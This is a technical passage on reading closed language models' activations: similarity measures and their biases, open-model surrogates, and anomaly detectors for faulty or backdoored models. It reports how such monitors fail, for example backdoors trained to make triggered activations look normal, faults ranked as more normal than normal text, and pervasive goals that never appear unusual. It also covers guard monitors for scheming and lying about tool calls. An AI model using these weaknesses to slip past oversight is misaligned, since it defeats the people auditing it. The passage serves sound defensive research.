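|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating them all together | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Multiplying them all by one number | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Adding one vector to them all | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
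| Distorting distances but keeping their order | Ignores | Can change | Ignores |
| Stretching a single dimension | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Some older measures also ignore stretching, but that can make them too permissive. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) describes a 2019 test on networks that differed only in their random starting point. CKA matched the corresponding layers, but several other common measures failed to.

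### When a few dimensions decide the score

Because CKA squares the entries of XᵀX, high-variance dimensions affect it far more than their share of the variance would suggest. Suppose one of 8,192 dimensions has a standard deviation 100 times that of each of the others. It accounts for about 55% of the variance but, with 1,000 inputs, more than 99% of ‖XᵀX‖². If two models each have such a dimension and the two are strongly correlated, CKA will be close to 1 even if the rest of their representations are unrelated. The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found in Qwen-2.5-7B would have this effect.

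*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case in a comparison of an image model with language models given captions of the same images. Three directions carried 80% of the CKA weight. The RSA score was 0.75 with only those three directions and 0.55 with all of them. Each model used the smaller directions consistently, so they were not just noise.

Researchers can clip extreme values or rescale every activation to the same length, but the choice can change the conclusion. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, measured how well the BLOOMZ language models matched image models at the middle layers. With both clipping and rescaling, larger models tended to match better, and the rank correlation between size and CKA was 0.70. With rescaling alone, it was −1.00. The correlation between size and neighbour overlap also reversed, from 0.84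 to −0.92.

### Why two unrelated models can score 0.89

CKA also depends on the number of inputs. Suppose X and Y are N × d matrices of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so the two "models" are unrelated.

- XᵀY has d² entries. Each is a sum of N products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is N. The numerator is therefore about N × d².
- XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about N, whose squares add up to d × N². It has about d² other entries with an expected square of N, which add N × d². The total is N × d × (N + d), and the same holds for YᵀY.

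Dividing the first by the second gives

CKA ≈ Nd² / (Nd(N + d)) = d / (d + N)

The expected CKA between two independent random representations with a width of 8,192 is 0.89 with 1,000 inputs, 0.50 with 8,192 inputs and 0.08 with 100,000. A CKA of 0.89 between two frontier models on 1,000 texts might therefore not reflect any real similarity.

Real activations often vary along far fewer directions than their width allows, which lowers the chance level. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average score when the inputs of one model are shuffled:

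chance level = √(D₁ × D₂) / (N − 1)

D is a model's effective dimension on those inputs. It equals the square of the model's total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along its principal directions. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, D is close to 1. If both models have an effective dimension of 50, the chance level with 1,000 inputs is only 0.05. For the four words, the chance level is 0.46, so the score of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks.

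The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(N − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and N is the number of inputs. It doesn't depend on the width of the representations. With k = 10 and 1,000 inputs, chance is 0.01. With k = 2 and four inputs, chance is 0.67, so the score of 0.75 is barely above it.

This bias can make a worse match look better. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to language model activations raised the uncorrected CKA. Murphy and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared two image-recognition networks with human brain recordings. For magnetic recordings, uncorrected CKA was as high when they shuffled the images as when they matched them correctly. After correction, the match with these recordings disappeared, and only a small match with brain scans remained.

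### Correcting the bias

The bias comes from the diagonal of the table of dot products. An activation's dot product with itself is always positive, and in a wide model it is much larger than the others, so the two tables resemble each other along the diagonal even when the models are unrelated. The unbiased estimator removes the diagonal. Let K and L be the two N × N tables of dot products with zeros on the diagonal, and let rᵢ and sᵢ be the sums of their rows. *MIRCID* (2026), a paper on modelling drugs, writes out the calculation, which in this notation is

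h(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σ Kᵢⱼ)(Σ Lᵢⱼ) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2 Σ rᵢsᵢ / (N − 2)] / (N(N − 3))

debiased CKA = h(K, L) / √(h(K, K) × h(L, L))

When the inputs are shuffled, debiased CKA averages exactly 0, so it can be negative. Shi and colleagues show that its standard deviation under shuffling is √(2 / (N(N − 3))) for N inputs, which is 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs but 0.71 for four.

This estimator corrects for the limited number of inputs but assumes that the researcher sees the whole activation. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) adds a correction for seeing only some of the features, as in recordings from a small sample of brain cells. This correction could be useful if an interface returned only part of each activation.

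A permutation test works for any similarity measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use this procedure:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Take the 95th percentile of all 201 scores as the threshold τ.
4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

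With a score of 0.92 and a threshold of 0.89, the calibrated score is 0.03 / 0.11 = 0.27.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. As in a layer sweep, this inflates the score, especially for deeper models. Gröger and colleagues handle this by applying each shuffle to all layers at once and recording the best shuffled match. If the texts include related inputs, such as ten paraphrases of each question, shuffling them individually breaks up the groups and makes the threshold too low.

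A permutation test is easy to pass. Two models will pass if they both arrange texts by length, even if they share nothing else. Researchers can control for this by choosing texts of equal length, much as they use text-only baselines with probes.

An N × N table for each model is enough to calculate all of these measures, including the shuffled scores. For 1,000 inputs, a table of distances has 499,500 distinct entries, while activations of width 8,192 contain 8.2 million numbers. A developer could therefore return the table, or compressed vectors that roughly preserve distances, instead of full activations.

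### Do models converge on the same representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. If this were true, a tool built on an open model might be more likely to work on a closed one. Their main evidence was that neighbour overlap between image and text representations, measured with k = 10 on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, rose with the capability of the language model.

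Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of image and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement.

Koepke and colleagues then tested the neighbour result on more data. They kept the 1,024 original queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items:

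| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photo of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make. When k, the number of neighbours compared, was kept at 1% of the collection, the overlap between the two models' neighbours stayed stable as the collection grew. Image and language models therefore agree on broad categories but not on fine detail.

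A larger collection makes the test stricter, because the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the query. Shi and colleagues argue that this explains at least part of the fall. But it can't explain all of it, since pairs of language models and pairs of image models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. In Shi and colleagues' own test, overlap between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random starts barely changed as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 items, while overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

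The original trend also doesn't hold for newer language models on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Koepke and colleagues extended the old trend line to recent models, and it predicted how well they matched an image model less accurately than guessing their average match each time. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

It is still unsettled whether models converge on the same overall arrangement of inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that they do, if the comparison ignores exact distances. The paper connects all the inputs in each model using the set of links with the shortest total length, and finds that more capable models share more links, even after calibration. However, these links always include the one from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour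 links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so the measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1.

They also found a weakness in how Gröger and colleagues calibrated CKA: the best real match and the best shuffled match can come from different pairs of layers. Suppose one pair scores 0.40 with a chance level of 0.05, and another scores 0.35 with a chance level of 0.30. The best match is 0.40 and the best shuffled match is about 0.30, so the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.14. Calibrating the first pair alone would give (0.40 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.37. If larger models have layers with higher chance levels, this can hide a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the best match changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, but at a fixed layer the trend kept its direction. The test included only three model sizes, so neither figure is strong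 evidence about convergence.

Language models' representations are much more similar to each other than to those of image models. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, six language models from different families ordered captions within the same category almost identically, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98.

### Comparing layers, versions and languages

Researchers can also use these measures to compare layers within a single model. Neighbouring layers usually score high because each layer adds only a small update to the residual stream. To compare what the layers contribute, researchers can subtract successive activations and compare the differences.

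The same method can compare stages of training or successive versions of a model. An auditor could save the activations for 1,000 fixed texts, then run the texts again after each update to see which layers had changed most. But a high CKA score wouldn't mean that an old probe still worked. If an update rotated all the activations together, CKA would be exactly 1, but the probe would use the wrong direction. The auditor should also compare the activations directly, which is possible when both versions have the same width.

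A comparison between two languages uses N sentences and their translations as inputs. A high corrected score would mean that the model arranges the sentences similarly in both languages, although shared names and numbers could account for some of the similarity. A comparison between a model and people can use a table of human similarity ratings in place of one model's distances.

### When can an open model stand in for a closed one?

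Researchers often study an open model and hope that their findings apply to a closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. In the main test, the models read a passage and answered a true-or-false question about it. The researchers recorded the log-odds (the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false"), deleted one sentence at a time, and measured how much the log-odds changed.

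For each pair of models, the squared correlation (r²) between their log-odds measures agreement on answers, and the r² between the changes after deletions measures agreement on reasons. The table gives medians across pairs.

| Questions included | Agreement on answers | Agreement on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
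| "True", and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

An earlier abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* concluded from the pooled results that agreement on answers substantially overstates agreement on reasons. The revised paper qualifies this conclusion because much of the gap comes from pooling. Good models give high log-odds when the answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false". Pooled together, these log-odds form two clusters and correlate highly between models, even if the models agree little within each cluster. The effect of a deletion is measured by comparing a question with itself, so the difference between clusters cancels out.

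Keeping only questions that both models answered correctly narrows the range of log-odds, which lowers their correlation, so the last two rows don't prove the opposite. The firmer result is that 0.45 is far below the 0.91 or more that the researchers got by repeating the same measurements. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on reasons was 0.17.

An open model can still be a useful guide on some questions. On the one-third of questions where one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, Qwen identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time, and guessing was right 29% of the time. On the other questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

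### What could hidden states add?

The log-odds depend on only one direction in the final activation. They equal z · v, where z is the normalised activation and v is the difference between the unembedding matrix's rows for "true" and "false". If v is (1, 0), a deletion that moves z by (0.1, 5) and one that moves it by (0.1, 0) both change the log-odds by 0.1, although the first changes the activation far more.

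Chlenski and colleagues could measure the activation's whole movement only in the five open models they ran. Across these models, how far a deletion moved the activation correlated strongly (a median r² of 0.84), but how closely the movement lined up with v correlated only weakly (0.20). If a closed model returned its final activations, a researcher could compare the distances directly, but would also need v to compare the alignment.

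With access to hidden states, a researcher could also test directly whether findings transfer. They could record both models' activations on the same texts and fit a linear map from the open model's activations to the closed model's, using many more texts than the open model's activations have dimensions. They could then check how well the map predicts the closed model's activations on held-out texts, use it to transfer a probe from the open model, and test the probe on labelled examples. If the two models' log-odds agree poorly, no accurate linear map can also match their answer directions. But good agreement doesn't show that such a map exists, because the log-odds test only one direction.

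Log-odds also require a short list of possible answers, so the study used only classification tasks. Activations are available at every position of any text, so a researcher could compare two models' activations on a long conversation or an agent transcript. Even a close match would not show that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

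## Can unusual activations be flagged without examples of the fault?

An auditor needs labelled examples of a fault to fit a probe for it, and there may be none. Anomaly detection needs only a trusted set, which contains examples on which the auditor assumes the model worked normally. The auditor records the activations on these examples, then scores each new activation by its distance from them. In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed using this approach, which he called mechanistic anomaly detection, to catch models that produce an output in an unusual way, even if the output looks fine. The simplest scores need only read access, but their performance in tests has ranged from perfect to worse than guessing.

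### Three ways to score an activation

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation h is from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted activations vary in that direction:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which are uncorrelated in the trusted set, average 0 and have variances of 4 and 0.25. Then

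D(2, 0) = √(2² / 4) = 1

D(0, 2) = √(2² / 0.25) = 4

Both points are 2 units from the mean. But trusted activations are often that far from the mean along the first dimension and almost never along the second, so (0, 2) is much more unusual.

This score assumes that normal activations form a single cloud around their mean. The local outlier factor (LOF) drops that assumption. It compares how densely trusted examples surround a new point with how densely they surround that point's neighbours:

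density(x) = 1 / average of max(distance from x to o, r(o)), over the k trusted examples o nearest to x

LOF(x) = average density(o) / density(x)

r(o) is the distance from o to its own kth-nearest neighbour, and it prevents near-duplicates from producing enormous densities. A LOF near 1 is normal, and a higher LOF means the point is more isolated than its neighbours. The table uses activations that are single numbers, with trusted values of 0, 1, 2, 50, 60 and 70, and k = 2.

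| New value | Distance to nearest trusted value | Mahalanobis distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0.78 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.02 | 8.8 |
| 75 | 5 | 1.48 | 1.0 |

The value 30 lies in the gap between the two clusters, but it is close to the overall mean of 30.5, so Mahalanobis distance ranks it as the most normal of the three.

An auditor with a supplied sparse autoencoder can also count the latents that are active on a new activation but were never active on the trusted set. The descriptions of those latents suggest what is new, which a distance can't do. However, many harmless latents are never active on a small trusted set. A latent that is active on 1 in 10,000 ordinary activations has a 90% chance of never being active in a trusted set of 1,000.

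### How large must the trusted set be?

Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix. A covariance matrix estimated from N examples has variation along at most N − 1 directions, so inverting it for activations of width d requires at least d + 1 examples. For the hypothetical model of width 8,192, the minimum is 8,193. With exactly that many, every trusted example gets the same distance, so the distances can't be used to tell typical examples from odd ones.

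Slightly more examples make the inverse computable but unstable. The estimate makes some variances far too small, so new normal activations seem too distant. If activations are Gaussian, their average squared distance is too high by a factor of about (N − 1) / (N − d − 2):

| Trusted examples | Factor at width 8,192 |
|---|---|
| 9,000 | 11.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 |
| 16,384 | 2.0 |
| 81,920 | 1.1 |

The distances of the trusted examples are not inflated in this way. An auditor who set the alarm threshold from those distances would get many false alarms, so the threshold should be based on normal examples held out of the fit.

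Researchers usually have too few examples and simplify the estimate instead. They may keep only the principal components, the directions in which trusted activations vary most. They may also shrink the estimate by mixing it with a matrix that has the same variance v in every direction:

Σ(λ) = (1 − λ)Σ + λvI

where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. *TrajGuard* (2026), a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), combines both remedies. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, they have these effects:

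| Estimate | Score of (2, 0) | Score of (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 1 | 4 |
| Top component only | 1 | 0 |
| Shrunk with λ = 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Keeping only the top component hides the unusual point completely, and shrinkage makes it stand out much less. This matters because faults may show up mainly where normal activations vary little. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most informative anomalies in what each layer adds to the residual stream appear in low-variance dimensions.

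That method uses a third simplification, keeping each dimension's variance but ignoring correlations. This hides faults that break a usual relationship between dimensions. If two dimensions each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the full distance is 1.0 for (1, 1) and 4.5 for (1, −1). Without the correlation, both distances are 1.4.

Averaging activations over a text can hide a fault here, as it can with mean-pooled probes. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives an example in which normal and abnormal texts have the same averages, so Mahalanobis distance can't separate them.

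### Models with a faulty rule for Bob

The main experiments on this approach use models that answer correctly for one character and wrongly for another. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". For example, under Bob's rules, a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high, and a city has more than 30,000 people if it is in one of the ten most populous countries.

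The trusted set contained only Alice's easiest questions, since people can check a model's work more reliably on easy problems. The researchers fitted a probe at each layer to predict Alice's answers and summarized each example by the probes' outputs, one number per layer. They then measured Mahalanobis distance between these summaries. The distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

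But every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every faulty one "Bob", so a detector could succeed by flagging the unfamiliar name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced "Alice" with 16 names that called for correct answers and "Bob" with 16 that called for the faulty rule. The trusted set used the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the "Alice" replacements. The test set used the hardest quarter, with the other 12 "Alice" replacements and 12 of the "Bob" replacements, so all its names were new to the detector.

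With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, the additional names improved detection only on the modular addition dataset and often made it much worse on the others. This suggests that the earlier success came partly from recognising a name.

### With unlabelled test data

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors in two settings. In the online setting, a detector had only the trusted set and evaluated each new example separately. In the offline setting, it could also use the unlabelled test examples, as an auditor could when reviewing a batch of past transcripts.

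The best offline score was "quantum entropy". It rescales activations so that the trusted set has a variance of 1 in every direction, and looks for directions in which the test data vary more than that. An example's score combines its ordinary Mahalanobis distance with its distance along the direction of greatest excess variance. This helps if many faulty examples have activations shifted in the same direction. If the fault shifts activations by 4, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 5 when half the test examples are faulty, but only to 1.0016 when one in 10,000 is.

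The average AUROC was 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.94 on Mistral 7B. The averages conceal large differences between datasets:

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn the faulty rule? | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five sets, four for Mistral) | 1.00 on each | Yes | 1.00 on each |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.79 | Yes | 0.98 |
| Population of cities | 0.54 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.62 | No | 1.00 |
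| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 0.57 | No | 0.81 |
| Science | 0.39 | No | 0.64 |

Johnston and colleagues say they excluded cases in which a model hadn't learned the faulty rule, but their published averages include some of them. Without the three sets that Llama failed to learn, the detector's average for Llama would be 0.90. An auditor still couldn't rely on the detector, because it performed close to chance on the population questions, where Llama did follow the faulty rule.

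The science questions have a separate problem. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even normal test examples differed sharply from the trusted set.

The detector's perfect score on Mistral for modular addition is also suspicious, because it separated the two groups of names even though Mistral had not learned the faulty rule there. Elsewhere, the detector did almost as well on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (an average of 0.93) as on those where it didn't (0.96). A detector that flags an unusual process even when the answer is correct, as mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to, would produce this result, but so would one that merely recognised which group a name belonged to.

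### With only the trusted set

The online scores were lower. The table gives average AUROC for the main combinations, with a dash where the paper reports no result.

| What the detector uses | Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Needs gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | LOF | 0.76 | 0.85 | No |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.74 | 0.82 | No |
| SAE latents | Number never seen in the trusted set | 0.74 | – | No |
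| SAE latents | Mahalanobis without correlations | 0.73 | – | No |
| Attribution | LOF | 0.73 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.64 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Probe shift | LOF | 0.74 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.65 | 0.85 | Yes |

Neither the attribution features nor the probe-shift features are available with only read access. The attribution features use gradients to estimate how much the model's answer would change if the output of an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention block) were replaced, for example by its average. The probe-shift features estimate how much such a replacement would disrupt a probe that predicts the model's answer.

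On average, using gradients gave almost no advantage, and on Llama the best score came from activations alone. Gradients did help in some cases. On Mistral, for example, when the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, LOF scored 0.96 with attribution features and 0.51 with activations.

The detectors that used activations tended to succeed and fail in the same cases. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of LOF and at 0.99 with that of the count of unseen latents. An auditor would therefore gain little by running all three.

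EleutherAI, the research group behind both studies, also published two progress reports. In one, *mad research update*, keeping only the top principal components gave an average AUROC of 0.80 on Mistral, compared with 0.87 for the full distance. Johnston and colleagues later reported 0.82 for the full distance, so keeping only the top components may lower AUROC by less than 0.07.

EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* traces much of Llama's poor performance to how close together its Alice-like and Bob-like activations were. The researchers divided the squared distance between the averages of the two groups by the total variance. This ratio predicted well how successful Mahalanobis distance would be, and it was lower for Llama than for Mistral. They concluded that a model could develop practically important faults that their detectors would not reliably catch, and gave the work lower priority.

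### When faults look more normal than normal text

A distance score can also rank faults as less unusual than normal cases. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) used harmless texts as the trusted set and nine numbers to summarise how a small model's internal state changed from layer to layer. On a hate-speech dataset, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of these numbers separated hateful from harmless texts with an AUROC of 0.644. Mahalanobis distance on the same numbers scored 0.444, so hateful texts tended to be closer to the trusted set than harmless ones were.

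The reason is that the average squared distance of a group depends on its spread as well as its position:

average D² = (squared distance from the group's centre to the trusted mean) + (the group's spread around its own centre)

Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, so normal ones have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 100. If the centre of the faulty activations is 3 units away by the same measure, but their variance in each dimension is only 80% of normal, their average squared distance is 9 + 80 = 89, which is below the normal average. Saghir found this pattern, a more distant centre with a tighter spread, in the hateful texts.

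The reversal did not occur on every dataset, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters. But an auditor with no examples of the fault can't tell whether the ranking will be reversed.

Length can also distort the scores. Another detector that Saghir tested separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but only 0.530 when the messages were similar in length.

### Newer tests

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested detectors on models with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Their method makes many small changes to the model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new example rises and falls with the loss on trusted examples. This requires the weights and gradients. The table compares it with two detectors that use only activations, Mahalanobis distance and TED.

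| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis | TED | Weight-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Trained to make triggered activations resemble normal ones | Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

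Mahalanobis distance worked well when an odd piece of text triggered the fault, but it barely beat guessing when the trigger was an ordinary fact about the user. Access to gradients made a large difference on the harder backdoors, unlike in Johnston and colleagues' experiments.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used larger models in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models, which read a conversation and judge whether it is safe, and tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from the training data, such as scheming, extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. They then added a term to each guard's score, the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from those on safe training conversations.

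With thresholds set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard based on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8% of the misbehaviour on its own and 44.8% with the distance added. The gain was largest for jailbreaks, where the detection rate rose from 46.3% to 64.7%. For insecure code, it rose only from 0% to 1.8%. Larger guards, up to 32 billion parameters, generally did better.

These distances came from the guard's activations, not those of the model that wrote the replies. Anyone with the text and an open model could use this method without read access to the monitored model. The result therefore doesn't show that Mahalanobis distance works better on the activations of larger models that are themselves at fault.

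### Unfamiliar activations and real faults

All these scores detect novelty, and most novelty is harmless. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recommends treating such distances as signals of familiarity, not of confidence in an answer. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%.

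The opposite error is also possible. If the model already behaves badly on some of the trusted examples, the detector learns to treat that behaviour as normal. A goal that influences everything the model does would never look unusual. Keenan and colleagues point out that the auditor has to trust the process behind the outputs in the trusted set as well as the outputs themselves, and that the audit may be meant to establish whether that process can be trusted.

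As with probes, most flags are false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose one text in 10,000 involves a fault, and the detector catches 90% of faults and flags 1% of normal texts. Among a million texts:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags (0.9%) are real. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, about one in 11,000. Measuring a rate that low would take tens of thousands of normal examples beyond those used to fit the detector. The rate also changes with the traffic. If 1% of users began writing in Swahili and the detector flagged nearly all their texts, the number of false alarms would almost double.

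Defenders of anomaly detection reply that flags can be useful even if they don't settle whether a text is faulty. In this example, the flags cut the texts to review from a million to about 10,000 and still include 90% of the faults. Reviewers can also reduce false alarms by adding harmless examples to the data that defines normal. When Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to this data, the share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the share of misbehaviour caught stayed at 44.8%.

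Another option is to test whether a whole batch of activations differs from the trusted set before judging single texts. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes this for attacks hidden in ordinary traffic.

A second check can remove most of the remaining false alarms. If it also catches 90% of faults and flags 1% of normal texts, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, it leaves 81 real faults and about 100 false alarms. Another score computed from the same activations would probably not be independent enough. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation score that takes little compute, then applying their weight-based method to the texts it flags. An auditor with only read access can't run that method, so the second check would have to be a text monitor or a human reader.

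## How much data must the interface return for each method?

The table shows how much data each method needs. P marks a figure from a published recipe, R marks a rule of thumb, and d is the model's width.

| Method | Positions | Layers | Examples to build | Examples to use | Supplied files | Access to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Last token or text average | 1 (R), or all to find the best | 90–900 labelled texts (P) | Any single text | None | Read |
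| Pooled or multi-layer probe | Every token, or those of the final turns | From 1 to all (P) | 3,000–152,980 labelled transcripts (P) | Any single text | None | Read |
| Logit lens | Any | Any, but later ones work best | None | Any single activation | Unembedding matrix, normalisation factors | None |
| Tuned lens | Every token to build, any to use | The final layer and each layer of interest | 65.5 million tokens (P) | Any single activation | Unembedding matrix, normalisation factors | Read |
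| Jacobian lens | Every token to build, any to use | Each layer of interest | 1,000 texts of 128 tokens (P) | Any single activation | Unembedding matrix, normalisation factors, a matrix per layer | Gradient |
| Supplied SAE | Any | Only those that match the SAE | 500 million tokens (P) | Any single activation | Encoder, decoder, descriptions | Read, for the supplier |
| Describer | 1–20 neighbouring tokens (P) | 3 to build, 1 to use (P) | About 1 million examples (P) | Any single activation | The describer, or access to a hosted one | Read, plus a second model to train |
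| Similarity analysis | Last token or text average | 1 per model (R) | None | 1,000 texts, the same for both models (R) | None | None |
| Anomaly detection | Last token or text average | 1 (R) | 10d trusted texts for Mahalanobis distance (R) | Any single text | None | Read |

The published figures show how much data researchers used, which may be more than they needed. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested linear probes on six models. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 with 90 labelled examples and 0.89 to 0.96 with 900. The second half of those 900 examples raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

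Training recipes for the tuned lens vary even more. *L³* (2026) fitted a variant on about 4.2 million tokens, a sixteenth of the original amount, but made 500 passes over them. *LatentLens* (2026) used 1.15 million tokens and found little or no improvement over the logit lens. But those tokens represented parts of images, so the result doesn't show that 1.15 million text tokens would be too few.

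### Storage for the hypothetical model

One activation in the hypothetical model takes up 16,384 bytes. For 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each, the totals are:

| Positions | 1 layer | 6 layers | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 16 MB | 98 MB | 1.3 GB |
| 20 tokens | 328 MB | 2.0 GB | 26 GB |
| All 1,000 tokens | 16 GB | 98 GB | 1.3 TB |

The choice of positions and layers can change the amount of data by a factor of 80,000. Changing the method often makes no difference. For example, a linear probe, CKA and Mahalanobis distance could all use the same 16 MB of activations. Activations from every layer take up 1.3 GB for all the tokens of one 1,000-token text, the same as for only the last token of each of 1,000 texts.

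Researchers can greatly reduce the data returned by searching for the best layer once and then requesting only that layer. For the 203 texts that Nguyen and colleagues used to fit their main probe, the hypothetical model would return 266 MB for all 80 layers and 3.3 MB for a single layer.

Lenses and describers need far more data because fitting them takes millions of activations. The tuned-lens recipe uses 65.5 million tokens, or about 1.1 TB at one layer. The final activations that serve as targets double this. Lenses for every layer would require 86 TB, which would take eight days to download at one gigabit per second. But the researcher only has to store one training step's data at a time, which is 262,144 tokens, or 4.3 GB per layer.

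Fitting fewer lenses would also reduce the download. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens usually works on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy, so a researcher might fit one at every fourth layer and download about 21 TB.

To train describers, Karvonen and colleagues used activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model. If each of their million examples had used 20 activations, the activations would total 328 GB for the hypothetical model.

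If the developer builds a lens instead, the researcher downloads only the finished file. One d × d matrix takes up 134 MB, and 80 of them take up 10.7 GB. The total grows if researchers read several points within each layer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) considers six points per layer plus two more overall, and finds that the lenses would have almost half as many parameters as the model. With the same points, the hypothetical model would need 482 lenses, which would take up 65 GB if every point had the full width.

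Using a finished tool can also take a lot of data if the question concerns averages. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) used 10 million tokens to measure how latent activity is spread across layers. The activations from every layer for that many tokens would take up 13 TB here.

### What to request and what must come back

An array of numbers is useless if the researcher doesn't know which token, layer and model version each vector came from. A usable interface needs at least these fields:

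| Field | In the request | In the response |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An exact identifier | The version that ran |
| Text | Messages or token IDs, with chat-template settings | Every token ID, including those the template added |
| Positions | Which tokens, from the prompt or the generated text | A position number for each vector |
| Layers | A list of numbers | The same list, with a statement of what 0 means |
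| Point within the layer | For example, after the MLP block | The name of the point |
| Normalisation | Before or after | The same, plus the divisor if after |
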